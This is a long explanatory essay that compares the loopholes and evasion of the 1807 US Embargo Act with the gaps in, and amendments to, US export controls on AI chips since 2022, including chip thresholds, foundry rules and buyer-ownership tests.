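# How the Embargo of 1807 Was Evaded, and What That Means for Export Controls on AI Chips

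## The 1807 embargo and today's chip controls in outline

The United States Embargo Act of 1807 forbade American merchant ships to sail for foreign ports. It took effect on 22 December 1807, during the Napoleonic Wars. President Thomas Jefferson had asked for it, hoping that the loss of American trade would make Britain and France stop interfering with neutral shipping. Congress widened and tightened the ban four times, extending it to exports by land in 1808, and ended it in March 1809. During those fifteen months, American goods continued to reach foreign buyers through both gaps in the law and smuggling.

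Since October 2022 the United States has restricted a much narrower trade. Companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The licence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. People get around these controls too. BIS has rewritten them several times, and its latest rule, of November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that use American chips without importing them.

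### Why Jefferson chose an embargo

Britain and France had been at war, with short breaks, since 1793. The United States stayed neutral, and its merchants profited from the war, largely by carrying other countries' goods. Patrick Callaway's *The Cost of Being In-between* (2019) cites calculations by Timothy Pitkin, a congressman of the time, who put exports of American products at an average of $44.8 million for 1805 to 1807, and re-exports of foreign products at $57.7 million. Much of the re-export trade began in the French West Indies. An American ship took the produce to an American port, where landing it made it count as American, and then carried it on to Europe. The British regarded this as French trade under a neutral flag, and in July 1805 a British court ruled, in the case of the ship *Essex*, that the stop in America did not make such a voyage lawful.

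The two powers then turned to open economic warfare. In November 1806 Napoleon issued the Berlin Decree, which declared Britain under blockade and closed the ports of French-controlled Europe to any ship that had called at a British one. Britain replied with Orders in Council, decrees that ministers could issue without a vote in Parliament. By the end of 1807 these orders barred neutral ships from trading with Europe unless they first entered a British port. Napoleon's Milan Decrees allowed French officers to treat any ship that did so as British property. An American captain bound for Europe therefore risked seizure by the French if he stopped at a British port and by the British if he did not.

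Americans also resented Britain's impressment of sailors. Royal Navy crews stopped American merchant ships to look for deserters and often took Americans as well. Early in 1808 Secretary of State James Madison counted 4,228 American seamen whom the British had forced into service since the start of the war, 936 of whom had been released. The worst incident came on 22 June 1807, when the captain of the American frigate *Chesapeake* refused to let officers of HMS *Leopard* search for deserters. The *Leopard*'s gunners opened fire, killing three men, and a British party took four sailors away. Three of the four were Americans whom the Royal Navy had impressed once before, according to *Embargo Act of 1807*, a history by the museum at Monticello, Jefferson's former home.

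Much of the public would have supported a war, but Jefferson held back, in part to let tempers cool and to give American ships abroad time to get home. The country also had little means of paying for a war. It had almost no internal taxes, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin told Congress that autumn that a war would have to be financed with loans.

Trade pressure seemed to offer an alternative to war or submission, and Jefferson's generation believed it had worked before. In the 1760s and 1770s, American colonists boycotted British goods to protest taxes such as the Stamp Act of 1765, and Parliament repealed some of them after British merchants lost sales. Callaway describes the embargo as a revival of that strategy. Congress had already tried a mild version in April 1806, passing a ban on certain British imports and then postponing it. Jefferson went to Congress in December 1807, after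 news arrived that the British meant to impress more sailors and that Napoleon intended to apply the Berlin Decree to American ships.

In his message to Congress, Jefferson mentioned only one purpose, the safety of "our vessels, our seamen and merchandize". The British and French could not seize ships that stayed in harbour. The larger hope was to force Britain and France to change their policies. Without American trade, the Royal Navy would lose a source of naval stores, the British West Indies would lose much of their food, and France would lose the colonial produce that American ships carried. People in Britain and France who suffered from the shortages would press their governments to lift their restrictions.

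This was a reasonable theory, and some well-placed people in Britain shared its premise. Alexander Baring, a London banker with American connections, argued in 1808 that Britain's trade surplus with the United States covered its deficits elsewhere and helped pay for its fleets and armies in the Mediterranean and the Baltic. Gallatin, who would have to enforce the embargo, was sceptical. He wrote to Jefferson on 18 December, "I prefer war to a permanent embargo", and cited hardship, lost revenue, the effect on the enemy and politics at home.

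### The embargo acts

The first act was short. The U.S. Congress placed an embargo on all ships in American ports "bound to any foreign port or place", except those sailing under the President's direction. Foreign ships could leave empty, or with whatever cargo was already on board when news of the law reached them. The act did not forbid imports.

Trade between American ports, called the coasting trade, also stayed legal, because a country with few good roads could not do without it. But a ship that said it was going from Boston to Savannah could sail to Jamaica instead. To prevent this, the law required a bond before a ship registered for foreign trade could leave for another American port. The ship's master or owner, with at least one guarantor, had to promise to forfeit double the value of the ship and cargo if the goods were not landed again in the United States. The collector, the federal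 customs officer in charge of the port, took the bond, and the collector at the port of arrival certified the landing.

The legal historian Leonard Levy, in *Embargo Acts (1807–1809)*, counts five embargo acts. The last four are the supplementary acts, and a further law ended the embargo.

- 22 December 1807: Congress forbids ships in American ports to leave for foreign ones.
- 9 January 1808: Congress extends the bond to vessels licensed for the coasting trade, and to fishing and whaling vessels.
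- 12 March 1808: Congress bans exports by land as well as by sea.
- 25 April 1808: Congress requires ships to load under the supervision of revenue officers and lets collectors detain a ship on suspicion.
- 9 January 1809: The U.S. Congress, in *An Act to enforce and make more effectual an act*, raises the bond to six times the value of ship and cargo and lets the President use the army, navy and militia.
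- 1 March 1809: Jefferson signs the Non-Intercourse Act, which replaces the embargo with a ban on trade with Britain and France alone.

By then federal revenue was collapsing and opposition at home had become hard to contain, while neither Britain nor France had withdrawn its restrictions.

### What BIS controls

Jefferson's embargo applied to nearly everything an American ship could carry, whoever the buyer was. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead uses one list that describes goods by their technical features and another that sorts countries into groups. A seller needs a licence to send a listed good to a country in a group for which that good is controlled.

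For AI chips, the most important group is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to send advanced chips to a D:5 country or Macau, and a presumption of approval for other destinations that need a licence. The presumption of denial still applies to those other destinations if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. An application to send chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in the Gulf would therefore face a presumption of denial.

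American licence requirements can still apply after goods leave the United States. An export is ordinarily a shipment out of the country, such as a California dealer sending a server to a company in Kuala Lumpur. If that company sends the server on to Shenzhen, it makes a re-export, which is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. If it sells the server to another company in Kuala Lumpur, it makes an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Either later step can need its own American licence, even if no American takes part.

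BIS also claims authority over some goods that have never been in the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can fall under American regulations if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Without this rule the controls would miss much of the trade, because most of the chips in question are made in Taiwan. Collectors in 1808 had no comparable authority. Once an American ship was at sea, they could enforce the law against its owner only through the bond and the prospect of seizing the ship when it came home.

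### Who sells to whom

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips but has other companies manufacture them. For example, TSMC of Taiwan makes the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022 and analysts still use as a unit of measurement. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Before the chip can go into a computer, it also needs packaging and testing, which a foundry may do itself or leave to a specialist firm.

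Most customers have little use for a bare chip, so the chips usually go next to a server builder such as Dell or Supermicro, which mounts them in a machine with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. According to Nvidia, the most powerful version of the H100 comes in partners' servers with four or eight chips each, or in an Nvidia-branded machine with eight.

The largest customers buy from the server builder or directly from Nvidia. Smaller ones buy from a distributor, which buys in bulk and supplies other traders, or from a reseller, which sells to final users and may never have dealt with Nvidia. Some buyers want the machines for their own use. Others are cloud providers, which keep the hardware in their own data centres and rent out its computing power over the internet. A cloud provider's customers can be in any country, and only data crosses a border.

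A server can thus pass through several owners in several countries before anyone switches it on. The companies at the start of the chain know the product best and their immediate customers fairly well, but they may know very little about the final user. Most problems with resale and false destinations arise between the server builder and the final user, where the firms are more numerous and often small.

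### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a way to tell an advanced chip from an ordinary one. Since 2023 its main yardstick has been total processing performance, or TPP, which the 2023 rule defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist mostly of such operations. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers by convention count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying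 by the bit length puts faster, less precise arithmetic on the same scale as slower, more precise arithmetic. If the results for different bit lengths still differ, the highest one counts.

For the H100 there is one trap. The datasheet from Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the most powerful version, but a footnote explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it the figure is half as large. BIS counts only dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing, so the correct starting point is 1,979 trillion operations a second:

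1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since half of 1,979 is 989.5 and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. That puts one H100 at more than three times the 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800.

The rule has a second test, based on performance density, for chips with a TPP below 4,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more comes under the same control if its density is at least 5.92. Without this test, a designer could offer small, efficient chips that each stayed under the main threshold, and a buyer could wire more of them together to get the same total performance.

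TPP measures a chip's maximum arithmetic performance and leaves out other features, including memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a large model. Nvidia's later H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP. People who estimate how much computing power a country or company owns often convert everything into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. By TPP, a chip that scores 7,916 counts as half an H100-equivalent.

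### The chip rules by date

The chip controls have expanded since 2022, though with reversals. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the expansion as progressive, "albeit in fits and starts", in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment.
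- October 2023: BIS rewrites the thresholds in terms of TPP and performance density and extends the licence requirement to more countries, with effect from 17 November.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, which also covers the weights (the learned numerical values) of certain AI models.
- April 2025: The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits.
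- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS replaces the presumption of denial for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS brings the remote-access rule into force, requiring licences for chips that go to data centres abroad serving companies from D:5 countries or Macau on a large scale, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

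### Loopholes and evasion

Goods can get past a control legally or illegally, and the two call for different remedies. A loophole is a way to defeat a rule's purpose while complying with its wording. Evasion breaks the rule, and the trader usually conceals it with false papers or a false destination. Leakage is everything that reaches the barred party by either means.

The same trip across the Canadian border could fall into either category, depending on its date. The act of December 1807 dealt only with ships, so a Vermont farmer who took a sled of flour across the border in February 1808 defeated the purpose of the embargo without breaking the law. After 12 March the same trip was smuggling. Congress had closed the loophole with a sentence of text, but stopping the sleds required officers at the border.

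Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the thresholds in the export rules and sold it openly. By contrast, a trader who declares that a shipment of H100 servers will stay in Malaysia and then forwards it to China is evading the rules. This form of evasion is called diversion, which means sending controlled goods on from their declared buyer or destination to a barred one. BIS could deal with the H20 by requiring a licence, but to deal with the trader it has to find out where the servers went.

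Sometimes an outsider cannot tell an offence from an honest accident. The bonds of 1807 made an exception for "dangers of the seas", and the Supreme Court applied it to a ship bound for Portland, Maine, that bad weather had driven into a West Indian port, where the local government detained it. A captain who had meant to go to the West Indies all along could tell the same story. The law may also be in doubt. In its remote-access rule, BIS took positions on the legal status of data centres that were serving Chinese companies before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster considers those positions "contestable". Until someone settles the point, lawyers can disagree about whether a particular data centre used a loophole or broke the law.

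### Coercion and denial

The embargo and the chip controls also differ in purpose. Levy calls Jefferson's policy "economic coercion against foreign powers as an alternative to war". In economic coercion, one country withholds trade to hurt another and offers to resume it if the target changes its conduct. Jefferson wanted Britain to revoke the Orders in Council and stop taking American seamen. He did not object to American flour feeding British sailors, and he would gladly have reopened the ports once Britain met his demands.

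Denial involves no such bargain. The sender tries to keep goods from a target that it thinks would use them dangerously. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its purpose as "restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities", and it named no concession that would lead it to lift the controls. Its announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), follows the same logic. If Chinese companies can rent computing power that they are not allowed to buy, the restriction on buying achieves less.

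Leakage affects coercion and denial differently. If half of the forbidden goods get through, a policy of coercion may fail completely, because the target changes its mind only if the shortage hurts enough. The sender then suffers all the harm of its own ban and gains nothing. A policy of denial would still keep out the other half, so the target would have less computing power than it wanted, or would get it later and at a higher price. But denial is more vulnerable to smuggling that reaches a few important users. A few large shipments of chips to a single capable laboratory might supply most of what the control was meant to withhold, whereas a few smuggled cargoes hardly relieve the broad hardship that coercion depends on.

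The embargo was meant to protect as well as coerce, by keeping ships and sailors out of foreign hands. In November 1808 Jefferson told Congress that it had protected them, even though the attempt at coercion had failed. The chip controls, meanwhile, have become more selective. An H200 has more than three times the total processing performance (TPP) that triggered the strictest controls in 2023, but since January 2026 a company that applies to sell one in China has had a chance of getting a licence.

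## Gaps in the wording of the rules and the amendments that followed

A trade rule has to name something that officials and traders can check. In 1807 Congress wanted to keep American goods from Britain and France, but a customs officer could examine only the ship at the wharf and its papers. BIS wants to keep computing power from the Chinese military, but a seller cannot know what a customer will later do with a chip. Both therefore relied on proxies, features that are easy to check and usually accompany what the rule is meant to stop. The embargo applied to ships in American ports that were bound for foreign ones. BIS has at various times used a chip's arithmetic speed, the speed of its connections to other chips, its number of transistors and the location of the buyer's headquarters. Anything without the named feature stays legal, even if it serves the barred buyer almost as well.

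### What the first embargo act left out

The act of 22 December 1807 had two sections. The first barred ships from leaving for foreign ports. The second required a bond for voyages between American ports, but only from ships with papers for foreign trade. Coasting and fishing vessels usually sailed under a licence instead, so their owners did not have to give the bond. A licensed schooner that went to the West Indies broke the first section, but the act set no penalty for this, and there was no bond for a collector to claim.

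Such a voyage could pay well. Between 1804 and 1806 the British West Indies got more than nine-tenths of their imported flour, meal and bread from the United States, according to Pitkin's figures in Jennings (1921), *The American Embargo 1807-1809*. Once the large merchant ships stopped coming, a small vessel with a few dozen barrels of flour would find eager buyers.

Congress passed the first supplementary act on 9 January 1808, 18 days after the original. It required the owner of a licensed coasting vessel to give a bond that the vessel would not go abroad and that its cargo would be unloaded in the United States. Owners of fishing and whaling vessels had to promise to bring their catch home. The act also made ships and cargoes that broke the embargo liable to forfeiture.

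Neither act covered goods that left the country by land. This mattered a great deal in Vermont, where farmers and woodsmen sold wheat, beef, pork, potash and timber to Canada. The historian Mark Bushnell writes in the news site VTDigger that Vermonters concluded the embargo did not apply to this trade, and that local customs officers agreed. It was unclear whether the law applied even on Lake Champlain, because much of the lake's commerce went north on lumber rafts, which were arguably neither ships nor vessels.

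On 12 March 1808, 81 days after the first act, Congress made it illegal to export goods "in any manner whatever". News of the first act had reached Vermont slowly, and on 4 January a newspaper in Randolph was still printing rumours that an embargo might be coming. Vermonters therefore had perhaps two months to use the gap and trade openly with Canada, in the middle of winter, when snow made the roads good for sleighs.

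Congress had been regulating the departure of ships as a proxy. The March act instead regulated the export of goods, which was much closer to what Congress cared about. Some traders still tried to stay within the letter of the law. They built wharves straddling the Canadian border, where an American crew unloaded a boat on one side and a British crew carried the goods to another boat on the other. In another case, men sailed two sloops of tea almost to the border, got off, and let a south wind carry the boats across. The new wording probably covered both tricks, since the goods still left the country, but it was harder to say who had exported them. The act also opened a gap at sea by letting the President permit merchants to send ships to fetch property they held abroad.

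The act of 25 April, 125 days after the first, dealt mainly with trade that claimed to be domestic. Congress had several requirements for it:

- Boats that worked only on rivers, bays and lakes needed a clearance from the collector and a manifest, a list of everything on board.
- Ships had to load under the eyes of revenue officers, so that the manifest matched the cargo.
- A ship with cargo could not sail to an American port next to foreign territory without the President's special permission.
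- Collectors could take charge of unusually large stocks of goods near the border, and could detain ships they suspected.

The rule on border ports used a different kind of proxy, the ship's destination. A voyage from New York to a harbour on the edge of British New Brunswick was domestic, and many such voyages were legitimate. Congress restricted them all because officials could not tell which cargoes would be taken across the border after landing. BIS took a similar step in Southeast Asia in 2026.

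### Chips made to fit under the limits

Under the chip limits of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its arithmetic performance had to reach 4,800 on essentially the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

BIS included communication because one chip cannot train a large AI model. Engineers spread the work over thousands of chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow links leave the chips idle. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, met both conditions. It scored 4,992 on the first and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

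Because the rule joined its two conditions with "and", Nvidia needed to change only one of the two numbers. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, it confirmed that it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, which had the H100's speed on the arithmetic that AI models mainly use, but links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 was more than three times over the limit on arithmetic, but its slower links made it lawful to sell.

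Slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. Engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. BIS had barred new sales of the H800 more than a year earlier, but companies could keep using the chips already in China.

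BIS revised the limits on 17 October 2023, 375 days after the first rule. It later explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revision removed the condition on links, so that 4,800 was enough by itself, and added the test of performance density. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* announced a further rule to revise and clarify the 2023 revision.

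Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Besides the main thresholds, the 2023 rule had a lower tier, for which a seller at least had to notify BIS before shipping to China. A chip fell into this tier with a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6, or with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a piece of silicon of about 814 square millimetres:

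TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

It therefore fell 32 TPP points short of the first pair of thresholds, and its density was too low to meet the second. It had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance.

For running a finished model, however, the H20 was much better than that figure suggests. A language model produces text in small pieces, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. It often spends more time reading than calculating, so memory speed matters most. The H20 can read 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the most powerful version of the H100, and it also has more memory. BIS had restricted calculating speed, which matters most in training, and Nvidia concentrated on memory speed instead.

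On 9 April 2025, 540 days after the revision, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so the government was again using communication as a proxy, which BIS had dropped in the revision. This time the government wrote to the company directly and did not change the published thresholds. A letter is the quickest way to close a gap, but other companies cannot read it in the regulations, and officials can reverse it as easily as they sent it. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant licences for the H20 after all.

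### Chinese designs in foreign foundries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip from Nvidia may try to design its own. It then needs a factory, and Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without American tools. TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea could make the chip, but under the foreign direct product rule they need an American licence to send a Chinese customer a chip above the limits.

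A foundry working from a customer's design may not know how powerful the chip is. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design files, and performance is hard to work out from those files anyway. A Chinese designer could therefore set up a front company in a third country, have it understate the chip's performance in its order, and send the finished chips on to China. BIS wrote in January 2025 that it had seen "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

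A few months earlier, in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under heavy American restrictions, and found silicon made by TSMC. The design matched an order from Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS placed Sophgo under restrictions in January 2025.

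To help foundries spot such orders, BIS had told them in October 2023 to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a very fast memory that sits beside the processor. But it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order pieces of silicon, called dies, with just under 50 billion transistors each, and have another firm combine several in one package.

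The foundry rule of 16 January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip for data centres, although a vast number of these chips are harmless processors, such as those in phones. The foundry or packaging firm must apply for a licence or overcome the presumption in one of three ways.

- The designer is on a BIS list of approved companies, which began with 33 names including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, or is an "authorized" designer. In general, authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another D:5 country, and give information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Since April 2026 a designer has also had to apply for the approved list, and can rely on authorised status for only 180 days after applying.
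- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging firms gives the same attestation.

The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. It does not use the customer's description of the chip. If the process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the threshold, but a package with two of them counts as 50 billion, which is over it. Because ordinary chips gain transistors every few years, BIS also wrote future increases in the threshold into the rule. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

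The second and third routes depended on the size of the chip and were open to almost any designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule of 19 November, narrowed who could use them. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that neither attestation now works for a designer in a country of concern, which includes China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or a licence. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay under the transistor limit.

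According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, the change reimposed restrictions from the Biden years that the administration had not been fully enforcing (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). If so, part of the gap between January 2025 and November 2026 came from weak enforcement, and better wording in the first rule would not have closed that part.

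### Who owns the buyer

The 2022 rule restricted shipments to China, so a Chinese company could still have chips sent to a subsidiary elsewhere. In October 2023 BIS added a test based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This closed the simplest route, but a company can easily move its headquarters on paper. Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, came under a newly formed Singapore owner three weeks after BIS tightened the controls, and its suppliers then shipped to it without a licence.

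The November 2026 rule adds a test based on destination. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files reports. BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion in these countries, much as Congress did in the border ports in 1808. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The rule also requires foundries, chip exporters and data centres to look into direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. Ownership and control are harder to fake than an address, though they are also harder to check.

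Another gap was in the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies and organisations. Sellers need a licence to send American goods to those listed, often including goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. For years an entry did not cover the named company's legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not yet named.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a remedy on 30 September 2025. Its affiliates rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least half owned by one or more of them. But BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027, so the rule is still suspended in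 December 2026.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry prolonged the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November. The ministry described this as part of carrying out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks. BIS has thus already written the text that would close the gap, and the US government is holding it back to bargain with. Congress never held back the supplementary acts in this way, although the embargo itself was meant as a bargaining tool.

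Aivres, an American company, benefits from a simpler gap. Its affiliate Inspur, a Chinese maker of AI servers, is on the Entity List. McGuire writes that American companies can still sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. BIS licenses exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not sales from one American address to another. Ending the suspension of the affiliates rule would probably not change this, since that rule restricts more buyers without changing the definition of an export.

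If Aivres sends the chips abroad, it is exporting them and must follow the rules for the destination. Until November 2026, it could supply a company in Singapore without a licence as long as the buyer did not appear to be Chinese. It was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. The new requirement for Singapore closes that route, but Aivres can still buy the chips.

### How long the gaps stayed open

The table counts the days from the rule that left each gap to the amendment that addressed it, whether or not the amendment worked.

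| Rule | What it left open | Amendment | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo act, 22 December 1807 | Coasting and fishing vessels without bonds | 9 January 1808 | 18 |
| The same | Exports by land | 12 March 1808 | 81 |
| The same | River craft without papers, unsupervised loading, voyages to border ports | 25 April 1808 | 125 |
| Chip limits, 7 October 2022 | Fast chips with slower links (A800, H800) | 17 October 2023 | 375 |
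| Revised limits, 17 October 2023 | Chips with less arithmetic and fast memory (H20) | 9 April 2025 | 540 |
| Guidance to foundries, 17 October 2023 | Orders under 50 billion transistors | 16 January 2025 | 457 |
| Foundry rule, 16 January 2025 | Attestations for designers in high-risk countries | 19 November 2026 | 672 |
| Chip limits, 7 October 2022 | Sales to Chinese-owned firms in the United States | None by 5 December 2026 | 1,520 so far |

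Congress closed its gaps in weeks or months, while BIS has taken one to two years. An older gap, Chinese companies renting computing power, dates from a 2009 BIS opinion that the agency reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

Legal procedure does not explain the difference, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue a final rule without asking for comments first, and BIS has put its main chip rules into force before the comment period ended. Part of the reason is technical. It was obvious that a law covering ships did not cover sleighs, but BIS needed evidence that a chip with slow links could train a large model nearly as well as one with fast links. Politics also played a part, at least for the affiliates rule.

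The delays also matter more for chips than they did for flour. A barrel of flour that crossed into Canada in February 1808 fed people for a few weeks before the buyer needed another, while a chip that a Chinese company bought in 2023 can run for years. BIS can stop further sales but cannot undo earlier ones, so a company that expects a gap to close has good reason to stock up.

But the quick amendments of 1808 did not save the embargo. Goods kept leaving the country even though, by the end of April, the law covered nearly every way of moving them out. Jabez Penniman, the chief customs officer in Vermont, warned Gallatin after the March act that timber would keep going to Canada unless he got "an adequate force".

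### Broad wording and narrow wording

Congress could have avoided the first three gaps by forbidding all exports in December 1807, but it would then have faced the spring's resistance sooner. In April 1808 the people of Burlington, Vermont, held a town meeting and asked Congress to repeal the embargo or exempt their state and Lake Champlain. They argued that banning trade with Canada did nothing to protect American ships and sailors, which was Jefferson's stated reason for the embargo. People at meetings in Castleton, Shelburne, Milton and North Hero also called for an end to the ban on trade in Vermont.

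They had a point that the broad wording made very little sense as protection, the stated purpose. But it made sense if Congress also meant to put pressure on Britain, since Congress could then hardly let Vermont supply a British colony with beef and timber.

Narrow wording has advantages. Nvidia could read the 2022 rule, calculate whether a chip was legal and invest in making it, while sellers of ordinary processors could ignore the rule. But a company that knows the exact limit can also design a chip to fall just within it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little ground to object when the product is legal. Regulators can make this harder by leaving more to the judgement of officials, as in the case-by-case review that BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced for certain chips. Companies then cannot guarantee approval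 by redesigning a chip, but honest sellers also cannot predict whether their exports will be approved.

The foundry rule is a compromise. Its presumption is extremely broad, but there are three ways to overcome it, which let most lawful trade through without a licence. BIS expected only 375 more licence applications a year. It also placed the reporting duties on the foundries, because few companies can make such chips. Congress had no comparable bottleneck in 1808. To control everything that might leave the country, it had to demand papers from boatmen on every river and bay, and to turn farmers with sleighs into potential offenders.

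Closing the loopholes hurts companies that had no part in the abuse. The attestations mainly helped small designers without approved status, and 이 reports concern in South Korea that its foundries and packaging firms will suffer. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung. A small Malaysian company with a harmless chip must now obtain approval from Washington, or its foundry must apply for a licence, even if the chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors. Singapore's government is asking affected companies how the new licence requirement will affect their business, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

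For chips, the broader wording still seems better. It burdens a limited number of firms, most of which already have export compliance staff, and chips bought through a gap that stays open for a year can supply a Chinese laboratory for much longer. The argument weakens as the presumptions spread to more countries and more ordinary products, because BIS would then need the cooperation of many more companies and of governments that never agreed to the controls.

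## Permits and exemptions

A broad ban blocks much harmless trade, and the government soon has to let some of it through. By the end of April 1808 Jefferson and Gallatin were deciding which merchants could send ships abroad and which shipments of flour between American ports looked suspicious. BIS now decides which Chinese companies may buy an Nvidia H200. Permit holders may use their permits for purposes that the officials who granted them did not intend.

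Permits are often worth most to people who intend to misuse them. Suppose flour sells for $6 a barrel in Baltimore, $8 in Boston and $20 in Jamaica. A merchant with a permit to carry 1,000 barrels to Boston makes $2,000 before other costs by going there, and $14,000 by going to Jamaica. The smuggler can pay more for the permit than the honest trader, and has more reason to lie about needing it.

### Voyages to fetch property

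When the embargo began, American merchants had unsold cargoes and the proceeds of earlier voyages in foreign ports. Imports were legal, but no American ship could leave to collect this property. The act of 12 March 1808 let the President permit owners to send a ship for it. The ship had to leave in ballast, carrying only weight to keep it steady and provisions for the crew, and the owner had to give a bond.

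Historians estimate that nearly 600 ships sailed under these permits. The permits fitted Jefferson's stated aim of protecting American property, but they also let captains take American ships to foreign ports, which the embargo was meant to prevent. A ship that left in ballast could still export American produce by loading flour from a small boat further down the coast. Contemporaries complained that some captains carried freight between foreign ports instead of returning home. Freight rates were high while so many American ships lay idle, and an owner could weigh the earnings against the loss of the bond.

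The claim was also hard to check. If a New York merchant said he had $20,000 worth of coffee in Havana, his own agents there held the proof.

### Flour certificates

Collectors could now detain coasting vessels on suspicion. In his circular of 6 May, Gallatin reminded them that the President was concerned about "unusual shipments", particularly of flour. Most coastal towns could get flour from farms inland, so a large shipment by sea might be meant for the West Indies. But some towns depended on flour from other states.

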